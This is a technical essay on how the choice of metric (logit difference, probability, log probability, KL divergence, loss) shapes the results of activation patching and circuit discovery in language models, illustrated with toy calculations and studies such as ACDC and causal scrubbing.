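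Log probabilities don't always show whether a patch promotes the correct answer. A patch that lowered only the logit of "John", from 5 to 2, would also bring the logit difference to 0. The probability of "Mary" would rise from 4% to 21%, but only because probabilities must add up to 1. The logit of "Mary" would still be 1 below that of the third token, which shows that the patch didn't promote "Mary" itself. Nanda recommends a similar check for factual questions. When the right answer is "Paris" and the corrupted prompt leads to "Rome", the logit difference between "Paris" and an uninvolved city such as "Berlin" shows whether the patch supports "Paris" in particular.

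One of Nanda's experiments may contain a false positive of this kind. The model has to name the city of the Eiffel Tower in the clean prompt and that of the Colosseum in the corrupted one. The tokeniser splits "Eiffel Tower" into "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower", and "Colosseum" into "Co", "los", "se" and "um". Patching the residual stream at either the third or the fourth token increased the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Nanda guesses that the model recognises the Colosseum at "se" but the Eiffel Tower only at " Tower". If so, the patch at the third token would raise the logit difference by removing information about the Colosseum, and the patch at the fourth would raise it by adding information about the Eiffel Tower.

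Flattening the output can bring the logit difference to 0 but not beyond it, so a patch that makes "Mary" more likely than "John", as B does, probably carries real information. Most single components have much smaller effects, so their results remain ambiguous. Using a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names can also help, because neither "Mary" nor "John" then has much of an advantage, and flattening the output changes the logit difference little.

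Heimersheim and Nanda compare five kinds of measure and mark only the logit difference as definitely prone to this error. They still trust it most when measures disagree, but recommend computing several, since the extra computation is negligible once the model has run.

### Raw and normalised logits

The right answer's logit is hard to interpret alone because it has no fixed zero point, though using it would seem to avoid the problem of the falling wrong answer. Adding the same vector w to every token's unembedding vector would add w·x to every logit without changing the model's predictions, so the logit of "Mary" could be 5 or 105. The added amount depends on x and can differ between prompts or between patched and unpatched runs, so a rise in the logit of "Mary" may mean only that all logits have risen.

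In practice, Heimersheim and Nanda find that raw logits tend to work, probably because the prompts in a patching experiment are so similar. A common improvement is to subtract the mean logit of the whole vocabulary, as *The Hydra Effect* does, which removes any shift that all tokens share. However, this compares "Mary" with the average token, and very few tokens in a real vocabulary are names, so a head that boosts names in general would still get almost full credit.

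Dividing one logit by another still gives a score that changes when a constant is added to every logit. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for a calculation written in symbols, in words or in Python code. Following earlier work, they scored each run by a normalised logit, the right answer's logit divided by the largest logit in the vocabulary. The score is 1 when the right answer has the largest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 4 and the largest is 5, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Adding 10 to every logit makes the score 14/15, or 0.93, and subtracting 10 makes it −6/−5, or 1.2. The model's predictions are the same in all three cases, and the logit difference between the two answers is always −1.

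The arbitrary constant can also affect the study's faithfulness score. To compute this score, the study subtracts the normalised logit with everything ablated from the normalised logit with only the circuit active, then divides by the same difference for the full model. Suppose the right answer's logit and the largest logit are 19 and 20 with only the circuit active, and 6 and 10 with everything ablated. The normalised logits are then 0.95 and 0.6. The full model's is 1, because the study keeps only prompts that the full model answers correctly. The circuit's faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.875. Adding 10 to every logit in every run changes it to 0.833. On a single prompt, the constant cancels only if the largest logit is the same in the circuit run and the ablated run.

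This probably doesn't undermine the study's main findings. Naganna and colleagues compared the shared neurons with random sets of the same size in the same model, and the shared neurons consistently did better. They also copied the shared neurons' activations from a format in which the model solved a problem to one in which it failed, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. That result is based on counting right answers, so no constant can change it. The exact faithfulness values are less reliable, especially for comparing the three models, because each model may have a different zero point.

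## Probability and log probability

The probability of the right answer is the easiest measure to read: a probability of 0.84 means that a model sampling its next token would pick that answer 84% of the time. Its natural logarithm, the log probability, is 0 for a certain answer and falls without limit as the answer becomes less likely. The toy runs score as follows, with each patch's change from the corrupted run in brackets:

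| Run | Probability of "Mary" | Log probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.844 | −0.17 |
| Corrupted | 0.042 | −3.17 |
| Corrupted, A patched | 0.212 (+0.170) | −1.55 (+1.62) |
| Corrupted, B patched | 0.576 (+0.534) | −0.55 (+2.62) |
| Corrupted, C patched | 0.016 (−0.026) | −4.14 (−0.97) |

B's effect is exactly twice A's when measured by logit difference, 3.1 times A's by probability, and 1.6 times A's by log probability. The negative component C appears weakest when measured by probability. Its effect is half the size of A's by logit difference, but less than a sixth the size by probability.

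### How much one logit is worth

These distortions follow from the softmax formula. Let z be the logit of the right answer and S the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all other tokens. Then

P = exp(z) / (exp(z) + S)

If the other logits stay fixed, differentiating gives the slope

dP/dz = exp(z) · S / (exp(z) + S)² = P(1 − P)

Probability changes fastest with the logit at P = 0.5, where a small rise in the logit increases the probability by a quarter as much. At P = 0.01 or 0.99, the increase is only about a hundredth as much.

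Larger changes are easier to calculate using the odds, P/(1 − P), which equal exp(z)/S. Adding 2 to the logit multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. This raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, a gain of 38 percentage points, but raises 0.01 only to 0.07 and 0.99 only to 0.999. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

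A sweep over layers or components looks sharper in probability than in logits, because probability magnifies effects near the middle of its range and shrinks the rest. In an Eiffel Tower experiment on GPT-2 medium, a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appeared as a jump in the probability of the right answer. Someone who saw only the probability curve might conclude that something decisive happens at that layer.

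The slope of the log probability is simpler:

d(log P)/dz = 1 − P

When the answer is unlikely, raising its logit by one raises its log probability by almost exactly one, so log probability behaves much like a logit, while probability barely changes. When the answer is already likely, the slopes of both measures approach zero. In the clean toy run, raising the logit of "Mary" from 5 to 8 doubles the logit difference from 3 to 6, but raises the probability only from 0.84 to 0.99 and the log probability only from −0.17 to −0.01.

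The slopes also determine which prompts contribute most to an average. Suppose a component adds 2 to the right answer's logit on each of three prompts, where the answer starts at probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. The gains in probability are 6, 38 and 1 percentage points, so most of the average comes from the prompt where the answer started at 0.5. The gains in log probability are 1.94, 0.57 and 0.01, so most of that average comes from the prompt where the answer started at 0.01.

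### Raised answers and lowered rivals

The probability of "Mary" depends on its own logit and on the sum S over its rivals, so a patch can raise the probability by increasing the logit or by reducing S. Patch A raises the logit of "Mary" by 1 and lowers that of "John" by 1, which brings the probability to 0.212. The earlier patch, which only lowers the logit of "John" from 5 to 2, gives the same probability. The log probabilities are equal too, so neither measure can distinguish a component that promotes the right answer from one that suppresses a competitor. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two operations probably involve different mechanisms, which a researcher may want to track separately. The individual logits show whether a patch raised "Mary", lowered "John", or did both.

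Components that favour a whole class of answers cause a related problem. If a head added 2 to the logits of both names after patch B, the probability of "Mary" would rise from 0.58 to 0.71, although the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would still be 1. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because it cancels the effect of such a head, but a researcher studying why the model predicts a name at all would want to include that effect.

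In return, neither measure is prone to the logit difference's false positives from patches that merely damage the model.

Some studies use both kinds of measure for different purposes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, tracks the model's growing preference for the right count with a logit difference, subtracting the mean logit of the two most likely wrong answers from the logit of the right one. To measure how far the model suppresses the right count, the study subtracts the right answer's probability from the probability of the answer the model gives. This probability difference isn't a linear function of the residual stream, so researchers can't divide it among components as they can the logit difference, but it does show how much more probable the wrong answer is than the right one.

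### Where a fact is recalled

Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether the choice between probability and logit difference changes findings. In one experiment, they studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. In an influential earlier study, Meng and colleagues had used probability to argue that the model recalls a fact mainly in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (for example, the last token of "Eiffel Tower").

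To check this, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens and different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". On average, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a probability of 49% and a logit 6.85 higher than the other prompt's answer. They corrupted the prompts either by swapping the subject for that of the paired prompt or, as Meng and colleagues had done, by adding random noise to the vectors that encode the subject's tokens. They then restored the clean MLP outputs at one position at a time, in windows of five adjacent layers.

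For each measure, they added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the corresponding total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subjects | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped subjects, the last token appears more than four times as important as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only slightly more important when measured by logit difference. With noise, the two measures disagree about which position matters more. The measures also differed with windows of three and ten layers, and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

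The slope of the softmax function is a likely explanation. A swapped prompt leaves the original answer with little probability, and when the starting value is low, changes in probability exaggerate the gap between large and small effects. If the answer starts at a probability of 0.01, a patch that adds 2 to its logit raises the probability by 6 percentage points, while a patch that adds 4 raises it by 35. The second patch's effect is twice as large in logits but almost six times as large in probability.

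The ratios for noise call for more caution, because a noised prompt has no wrong answer of its own. Zhang and Nanda kept the answer to the paired prompt as the foil, but nothing in the noised prompt favours that answer. So the figure of 0.77 doesn't prove that the middle tokens matter more. The experiment does show that the strong concentration on the last token depends partly on measuring in probability.

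The same tendency appeared in a smaller test, in which a four-layer model without MLP blocks completed the documentation of Python functions. With token swaps, the logit difference identified seven combinations of head and position, while probability identified only two of them.

### The floor under negative components

A probability can't fall below zero. In a denoising experiment, the right answer to the clean prompt usually starts out unlikely, so a negative component can barely lower its probability further, which makes the component's effect hard to detect.

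Zhang and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on 500 prompts from the indirect object task, corrupted the prompts by replacing the second mention of the subject with the other name, and patched the 144 attention heads one at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Using logit difference, they detected both negative heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number first, then head number), but using probability they missed 11.10.

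When effects were measured in probability, their mean was 0.003 and their standard deviation 0.015, so a negative head had to score below −0.027 to be detected. The original answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could score below −0.03. A negative head therefore had to remove at least nine tenths of that probability to reach the threshold. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, removing roughly three quarters of it, and was not detected.

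Two variations support this explanation. When the researchers corrupted the same token with noise, the right answer kept an average probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both negative heads. When they replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the right answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither head, although the logit difference still detected both.

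However, noise isn't a good remedy. In the noised runs, head 0.10 also appeared negative when measured by probability, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupted the head's normal behaviour, since it sits in the first layer and reads the noised vectors directly.

Probability can also miss helpful components. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names with random ones, they found only one of the three name movers (head 9.9) and neither negative head using probability, but found all five heads using the logit difference.

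The floor mainly affects denoising. Noising starts from the clean run, where the right answer is likely, and disrupting a negative component there raises the probability. In the toy model, removing C's effect from the clean run would raise the logit of "Mary" from 5 to 6 and its probability from 0.84 to 0.94. That gain of 9 points is more than three times the size of C's effect in the corrupted run. If the model is already almost certain of the right answer, the ceiling limits how far the probability can rise.

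Log probability has no lower bound, since halving a probability lowers its log by 0.69 whether the probability starts at 0.6 or at 0.0006. In the toy example, patch C lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and its log probability by 0.97. Zhang and Nanda didn't test log probability, but by this reasoning it should have detected the negative heads that probability missed.

Dividing by the corrupted probability also removes the floor's effect, but less safely. Stolfo and colleagues had used such a score in a study of arithmetic, averaging the relative rise in the right answer's probability and the relative fall in the wrong answer's. Zhang and Nanda applied it to GPT-J and got extremely pronounced peaks with token swaps. They traced these to the first term, whose denominator, the right answer's probability in the corrupted run, was usually tiny. When a probability is small, adding d to the logit multiplies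 the probability by about exp(d), so the relative rise is about exp(d) − 1 and grows exponentially with d. The logarithm of the ratio is the change in log probability, which grows in proportion to d.

### Tasks with several right answers

Probability has one practical advantage, which is that the probabilities of different tokens can simply be added. This matters for the task with years, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, introduced. For a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", whose start year has the ending YY (here 32), they defined the probability difference as

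PD = Σ p(y) over y > YY − Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY

The score is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years, so it runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. Since the two totals add up to at most 1, invalid years received at most about 0.09 on average.

The probability difference ignores how the model distributes probability among the valid years. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after YY minus that of the year just before it. GPT-2 small scored 6.0% on this measure.

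They then tested their circuit, which consists of the last four MLP blocks and a few attention heads, by giving everything outside it a prompt whose start year ended in 01, for which nearly every ending is valid. The circuit did slightly worse than the full model on probability difference (72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score) and slightly better on cutoff sharpness (8%). When they instead gave the 01 prompt only to the circuit, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

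The score expected by chance depends on the start year and is not always 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over the hundred endings would score 0.34 for a start year of 32, because 67 endings are valid and 33 are not, and −0.62 for a start year of 80. These baselines average close to 0 over a balanced set of start years, but they make scores for individual prompts hard to compare.

### A logit difference for sets of answers

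Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used the probability difference for this task and for subject-verb agreement, where several verbs may fit after "The keys on the cabinet". They generally preferred the logit difference because it may be better at detecting negative components, but they held that it works only with one right and one wrong answer, "being unnormalized".

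That restriction isn't necessary, because log odds exist for sets of tokens as well as for single ones. If R is the set of right answers and W the set of wrong ones, the logarithm of the ratio of their total probabilities is

log(P(R) / P(W)) = log Σ exp(zᵢ) over i in R − log Σ exp(zⱼ) over j in W

The softmax denominator cancels, as it does for two tokens, and adding a constant to every logit does not change the result. If each set has one member, the formula reduces to the ordinary logit difference. The result has no lower or upper bound.

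A simpler alternative is to subtract the mean logit of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. To compare the options, suppose that the third token in the toy example is "her" and counts as right alongside "Mary":

| Run | Probability difference | Mean logit difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92 | 2 | 3.13 |
| Corrupted | −0.69 | −2.5 | −1.69 |
| Corrupted, A patched | −0.15 | −1 | −0.31 |
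| Corrupted, B patched | 0.58 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| Corrupted, C patched | −0.73 | −3 | −1.87 |

Patch C lowers the mean logit difference by 0.5 but the log ratio by only 0.19, because the two measures weight the right answers differently. The mean weights them equally, regardless of their probabilities. For a small change, the log ratio weights each right answer by its share of their total probability. In the corrupted run, "Mary" has only 27% of that total and "her" has the rest, so lowering the logit of "Mary" has little effect on the log ratio.

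The mean logit difference is linear in the final residual stream, apart from normalisation, so direct logit attribution still works. But on the task with years, it gives the logit of a remote year as much weight as that of a likely one, although Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year. The log ratio gives more weight to probable answers, but its weights change with the logits, so it doesn't split exactly into one term per component. It also includes an offset that depends on the sizes of the two sets, but this is fixed for each prompt and cancels when a patched run is compared with an unpatched one.

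Tigges and colleagues' objection does apply to a third version, which Zhang and Nanda used in 2023. They added up the logits of all years above the start year and subtracted the sum for all years below it. For a start year of 32, the first sum has 67 terms and the second has 32, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the score by 35 without changing the predictions. Using means instead of sums removes the problem. The summed version nevertheless gave sensible results with token swaps. It detected five heads, four of them in Hanna and colleagues' circuit. Summed probability detected three of those four and no other heads.

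Geng and colleagues compared the mean logit difference with the probability difference on a larger scale. They made variants of known circuits by swapping edges, then checked how often each measure scored the worse of two variants higher. On the task with years, the worse variant was the one that gave a valid year less often when activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from other prompts. The mean logit difference scored the worse variant higher in 9.2% of 16,110 pairs, and the probability difference did so in 2.7%. Among circuits that automated methods had found for this task, the rates were about 17% and 9%. A plausible reason is that the mean logit difference weights all years equally, while a circuit's top answer depends almost entirely on the most likely years. The log ratio would avoid this problem, but they didn't test it.

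The probability difference doesn't have this advantage in every setting. When Geng and colleagues set the activations outside the circuit to zero, the probability difference made errors in 29.7% of pairs on the same task, compared with 24.6% for the mean logit difference. On the indirect object task, which has one right answer, it ranked the worse variant higher in 9.8% of pairs, and the logit difference did so in 2.9%. On the Python task, its error rate was 53%, compared with 6% for the logit difference. The score on that task is the probability of one right option minus the total probability of several wrong ones. A circuit that gives almost no probability to any of these options scores about 0, which may be higher than the score of a better circuit that still gives more probability to the wrong options than to the right one.

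Recent studies use different measures for such tasks. Geng and colleagues relied mainly on KL divergence and also computed the mean logit difference and the probability difference. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) may come closer to the log ratio. It scores the task with years by the "logit difference between the aggregated probability mass" on the right and wrong answers. If "logit" there means the logarithm of a probability, this measure is the log ratio. If the study subtracted the totals directly, it is the probability difference and has the same floor.

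## KL divergence and loss

A logit difference or a probability can only be computed once someone has named the right answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no right answer, because it compares the whole output of one run with the whole output of another. If P is the clean run's distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution from a patched or ablated run, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

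Each term is the fall in one token's log probability, weighted by the token's probability in the clean run. From the clean toy run to the corrupted one, the log probability of "Mary" falls by 3, that of "John" rises by 3, and that of the third token stays the same. The divergence is therefore 0.844 × 3 − 0.042 × 3, or 2.41.

| Run | KL from the clean run | With P and Q exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 |
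| Corrupted | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Corrupted, A patched | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| Corrupted, B patched | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Corrupted, C patched | 3.22 | 2.56 |

A lower KL divergence is better. Patch A reduces it by 1.42 and patch B by 2.22, so B gets about 1.6 times as much credit as A, as it does with log probability.

The last column shows that the order of the two distributions matters. With the clean run first, as is usual in circuit studies, patch C adds 0.82 to the divergence and clearly shows up as a negative component. With the patched run first, it adds only 0.16, because the weights then come from the patched run. "Mary" has a probability of under 2% in that run, so a further fall adds little to the divergence.

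KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions match exactly, and it rises when a circuit overshoots as well as when it falls short. If a circuit gives "Mary" a logit of 8 instead of 5, its divergence from the clean run is 0.31, which is higher than after patch B.

One drawback of KL divergence is that it also counts changes unrelated to the task. If the logit of the third token rose from 3 to 5 in the clean run, the logit difference between the names would stay at 3, but the divergence would be 0.32. This matters in practice because on the indirect object task about half of GPT-2 small's probability, and so about half the weight in the sum, falls on words other than the right name. The divergence also has no sign, so it alone doesn't show whether a change helped or hurt the right answer. Its gradient vanishes at the clean run, which is a problem for gradient-based scoring.

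### The search in ACDC

ACDC, the algorithm that removes edges one at a time, uses KL divergence by default. Conmy and colleagues describe the search as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Take the full graph as the candidate circuit, and sort its components from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, remove one incoming edge provisionally. The component now receives the sender's corrupted activation along that edge, as it does along every edge removed earlier.
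4. Compute the average KL divergence of the candidate's output from the full model's output on the clean prompts. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat until the search has tried every edge.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so the damage can add up over many removals. The order in which the search tries edges can also change the result, as it did in one experiment.

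On 50 prompts from the indirect object task, with τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit with nine attention heads. All nine belong to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, and they are enough to perform the task. ACDC found the two negative heads only when the researchers lowered τ to about 0.004, and the resulting 443-edge circuit also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

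The toy model suggests why a search can easily drop negative components. Removing C's effect from the clean run raises the logit of "Mary" from 5 to 6, which gives a divergence of 0.05. Removing a helpful component of the same size lowers the logit to 4, which gives a divergence of 0.08. With a threshold of τ = 0.0575, the search would keep the helpful component and drop C.

### ACDC with the logit difference instead

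ACDC can run with any measure, and Conmy and colleagues tried several. When the search maximises logit difference, it removes every component that lowers that difference. With this measure, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold, and some small circuits performed the task more strongly than the full model, with a logit difference above 15 compared with about 4 for the full model.

Conmy and colleagues found the search unstable when its goal was to match the model's logit difference. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference of the shrinking circuit ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, against a target of 3.55. Whenever the circuit's logit difference is above the target, removing a helpful component brings it closer, so the search discards components that it would have kept a few steps earlier. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the order of removal.

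KL divergence compares the outputs on each prompt over the whole vocabulary, so an excess on one prompt can't offset a shortfall on another. However, removing one component can still partly undo the effect of removing another.

To measure the difference, the researchers checked how well ACDC recovered circuits previously found by hand. Lowering the threshold makes the search keep more of the known edges, but also more of the other edges. Plotting the share of known edges kept against the share of other edges kept gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random guessing.

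| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Years | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 |

The task's own measure is the probability difference for the years task and the logit difference for the other two. KL divergence did much better than these measures on two tasks, even though the original researchers had used the tasks' own measures to find those circuits.

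KL divergence mainly helped ACDC, however. A method that ranks components by gradients did slightly better with the task measures on all three tasks. A method that learns which components to keep did better with KL divergence only on the indirect object task (0.823 against 0.707). Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence only the "least flawed" of the measures they tried, and the hand-made circuits they used as the standard are probably incomplete.

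A search guided by KL divergence can also return a circuit that fails at the task. On the Python task, one such circuit had 34 edges and an average logit difference of −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model. A circuit found using the logit difference had an average logit difference of 0.32 and a lower KL divergence than the first circuit (0.67 against 1.2), although it was also larger, with 98 edges.

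### Cross-entropy loss

The cross-entropy loss is the negative log probability of the correct token, averaged over prompts. Language models learn by minimising it. In the toy example, it is 0.17 for the clean run and 3.17 for the corrupted run. On ordinary text, the correct token is the next one in the text, so researchers can measure the loss without designing a task.

The loss is zero when a run assigns probability 1 to the correct token, whatever the full model predicts, so a circuit can have a lower loss than the model it is meant to explain. If the full model assigns probability 1 to the correct token, KL divergence and the circuit's loss are equal. They differ when the full model assigns that token a lower probability.

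Two runs with equal loss can also behave differently. Patch A and the patch that only lowers the logit of "John" from 5 to 2 both give a loss of 1.55, but the model's top answer is "John" after patch A and the third token after the other patch, with a probability of 58% in each case. KL divergence differs only slightly between the two (0.99 and 0.91), because "Mary" has most of the weight in the calculation.

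### Equal loss, different outputs

*Causal scrubbing* (2022) is a method for testing a hypothesis about what each part of a model computes. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. Where the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, any input will do. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements shouldn't change the average loss. The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered:

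100 × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are paired with shuffled labels. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, and its inventors warn against reading it as a real fraction.

Shuffled labels are a lenient baseline, because a confident model has a higher loss on them than a model that splits its probability evenly between the possible answers. Suppose the toy model does equally well on prompts whose answer is "Mary" and on prompts whose answer is "John", in equal numbers. After shuffling, it is right half the time, and its average loss is 1.67. A scrubbed model that gave each name a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, so it would recover 65% of the loss even though its output contains no information about which name is right.

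A more basic objection is that the average loss can stay the same while the outputs change. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with a small program whose workings are known. The program should add up a list of digits followed by either −1 or 1, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. Suppose a hypothesis wrongly claims that the program ignores the last number. Testing this by swapping in the last number from another input changes many of the outputs, but the average error is still 2.

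To test this hypothesis, causal scrubbing replaces the last number with one from another input. Half the time the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter of cases the sum drops by 2, which cancels the mistake, and in the remaining quarter it rises by 2, which makes the error 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though half the outputs have changed.

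*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on each input separately, which would expose this case. It would miss a case like the two toy patches above, where the loss is equal on the same prompt. Comparing the outputs directly would catch both cases.

*Causal Scrubbing* considers comparing outputs but rejects the idea. Some of what a model does is noise, and a hypothesis that had to reproduce the full output would have to explain the noise too. By that standard, even a model with random weights would need an explanation. This is a fair defence of comparing losses instead when the question is why a model performs well, but a weaker one when the question is what the model computes, especially on tasks where it often fails, since a high loss leaves more room for errors to cancel.

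### Circuits defined by a loss target

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) built a large OpenAI study around a loss target. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for circuits on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

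Their circuit for a task is the smallest one they could find that has a cross-entropy loss of 0.15 on that task when everything outside it is fixed at its average activation over the training data. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. Reaching this target shows that the circuit does the task well, but not that it behaves like the full model, because the target is the same whatever the full model's loss is.

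The search learns which units to keep by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each unit. The researchers then adjust the number of units until the circuit just meets the target. Because the pruned models are often badly calibrated, the researchers also fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, though they admit it's unclear whether this is principled. The scale can determine whether a circuit meets the target. If only two answers are possible, a logit difference of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, which misses the target. Doubling every logit reduces the loss to 0.13, which meets it, even though the circuit itself is unchanged.

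By this standard, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and 9 connections. When Gao and colleagues removed the circuits but left the rest of the network running, performance got much worse, so the circuits are at least necessary for the tasks.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on English text and mostly confirmed the difference in size. He also showed that a low loss guarantees little, because the search can reach one even on a nonsensical task. The original task was to continue sentences like "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". When Drori changed the required answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, the search still found a circuit of about 30 units with a loss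 below 0.05. The original task needed about 10 units for a similar loss.

KL divergence from the full model would presumably have rejected the nonsense circuit, but it might not have caught another problem Drori found. In a simplified indirect object task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people, and the search used only prompts where the two were of opposite sexes. On those prompts, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person. Of 100 searches, 77 met the target of 0.15, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people were of the same sex, whereas the full model got 81% of those same-sex prompts right. Because both rules give the same answers on the search prompts, matching the model's outputs there would only partly distinguish them.

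Drori also found that pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation magnifies whatever is left. A circuit can therefore reach a low loss while retaining only a small part of the signal for the right answer. When he fixed the normalisation at its values in the full model, the circuits needed to be much larger. He also set removed units to zero rather than to their averages, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues.

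### Where the measures disagree

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, used KL divergence, accuracy and loss for different purposes in one procedure. The procedure trains the model to need fewer edges, rather than searching for a small circuit in a fixed model. Each round removes the lowest-scoring edges, at first 30% of those that remain, and then trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to compensate for their removal. The training minimises the KL divergence of the reduced model's output from the original model's. Senthil Kumar avoided a loss based on the correct answers because the adapter could then have relearned the task through the remaining edges.

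The procedure accepts a cut only if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by at most 5%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so the 5% limit allows the loss to rise by about 0.05. If a cut fails, the procedure undoes it and tries a smaller one.

He ran this on four tasks and eight models, three times each, and tested the final circuits on new prompts:

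| Task | Median KL divergence | Median accuracy of circuit | Median accuracy of original model | Circuits within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.048 | 97.8% | 99.6% | 24 of 24 |
| Repeated words | 0.081 | 95.1% | 96.5% | 19 of 24 |
| Python documentation | 0.089 | 99.4% | 100% | 24 of 24 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.254 | 77.7% | 76.4% | 24 of 24 |

The KL divergence is measured from the full model with its adapter, not the original model. The agreement circuits have the highest divergence by far, yet all 24 meet the accuracy tolerance, and the typical one is slightly more accurate than the original model. The only five circuits that fail are on the task with repeated words, where the divergence is much lower, and they miss the tolerance by a median of only 0.9 points.

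Accuracy on the agreement task depends only on which of two verb forms has the higher logit, while KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all possible next words. The original model gets nearly a quarter of these prompts wrong, so a circuit can match its accuracy while making different mistakes. This happened in an earlier version of the experiment, which treated all the attention heads in a layer as one component. Those agreement circuits chose the same verb form as the original model on only 74% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model.

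The same earlier version shows that one circuit can recover more of the logit difference than another and still have a higher KL divergence. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the circuit recovered 58% of the full model's logit difference, measured from the fully ablated model, and had a KL divergence of 0.025. For Qwen3-4B on the agreement task, the circuit recovered 106% and had a divergence of 0.305.

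KL divergence gives little weight to answers that the model has nearly ruled out, so it can stay low even when the logit difference shrinks a lot. If the logit of "John" rose from 2 to 3 in the clean toy run, the logit difference would fall by a third, but the divergence would be only 0.03.

Circuits with the same accuracy can also differ widely in divergence. In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit for the indirect object task had a KL divergence of 0.056 from the original model, while a circuit with matching accuracy, found without training, had a divergence of 0.50. Much of that gap is by design, since the adapter was trained to reduce KL divergence. Predicting the original model's mistakes is a fairer test because the procedure didn't aim for it directly. The condensed circuits did this better than untrained circuits of equal size in 10 of the 11 cases where Senthil Kumar could make the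 comparison. All 11 cases were on the agreement and repeated-word tasks. He also didn't train a version on the right answers alone, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using KL divergence.

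## Patching effects as importance scores

A measure gives one number for each run of the model. To compare components, researchers usually express a patch's effect as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For denoising, with M as the chosen measure, the normalised effect is

(M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean value. Noising starts from the clean run, so its counterpart measures damage:

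(M(clean) − M(patched)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

The noising score is 0 if the patch leaves the measure at its clean value and 1 if it brings the measure to its corrupted value. The table gives both scores for the toy components, on the assumption that noising a component in the clean run exactly reverses the logit changes that denoising it causes in the corrupted run.

| Measure | A, denoised | B, denoised | C, denoised | A, noised | B, noised | C, noised |
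|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Probability | 0.21 | 0.67 | −0.03 | 0.33 | 0.79 | −0.12 |
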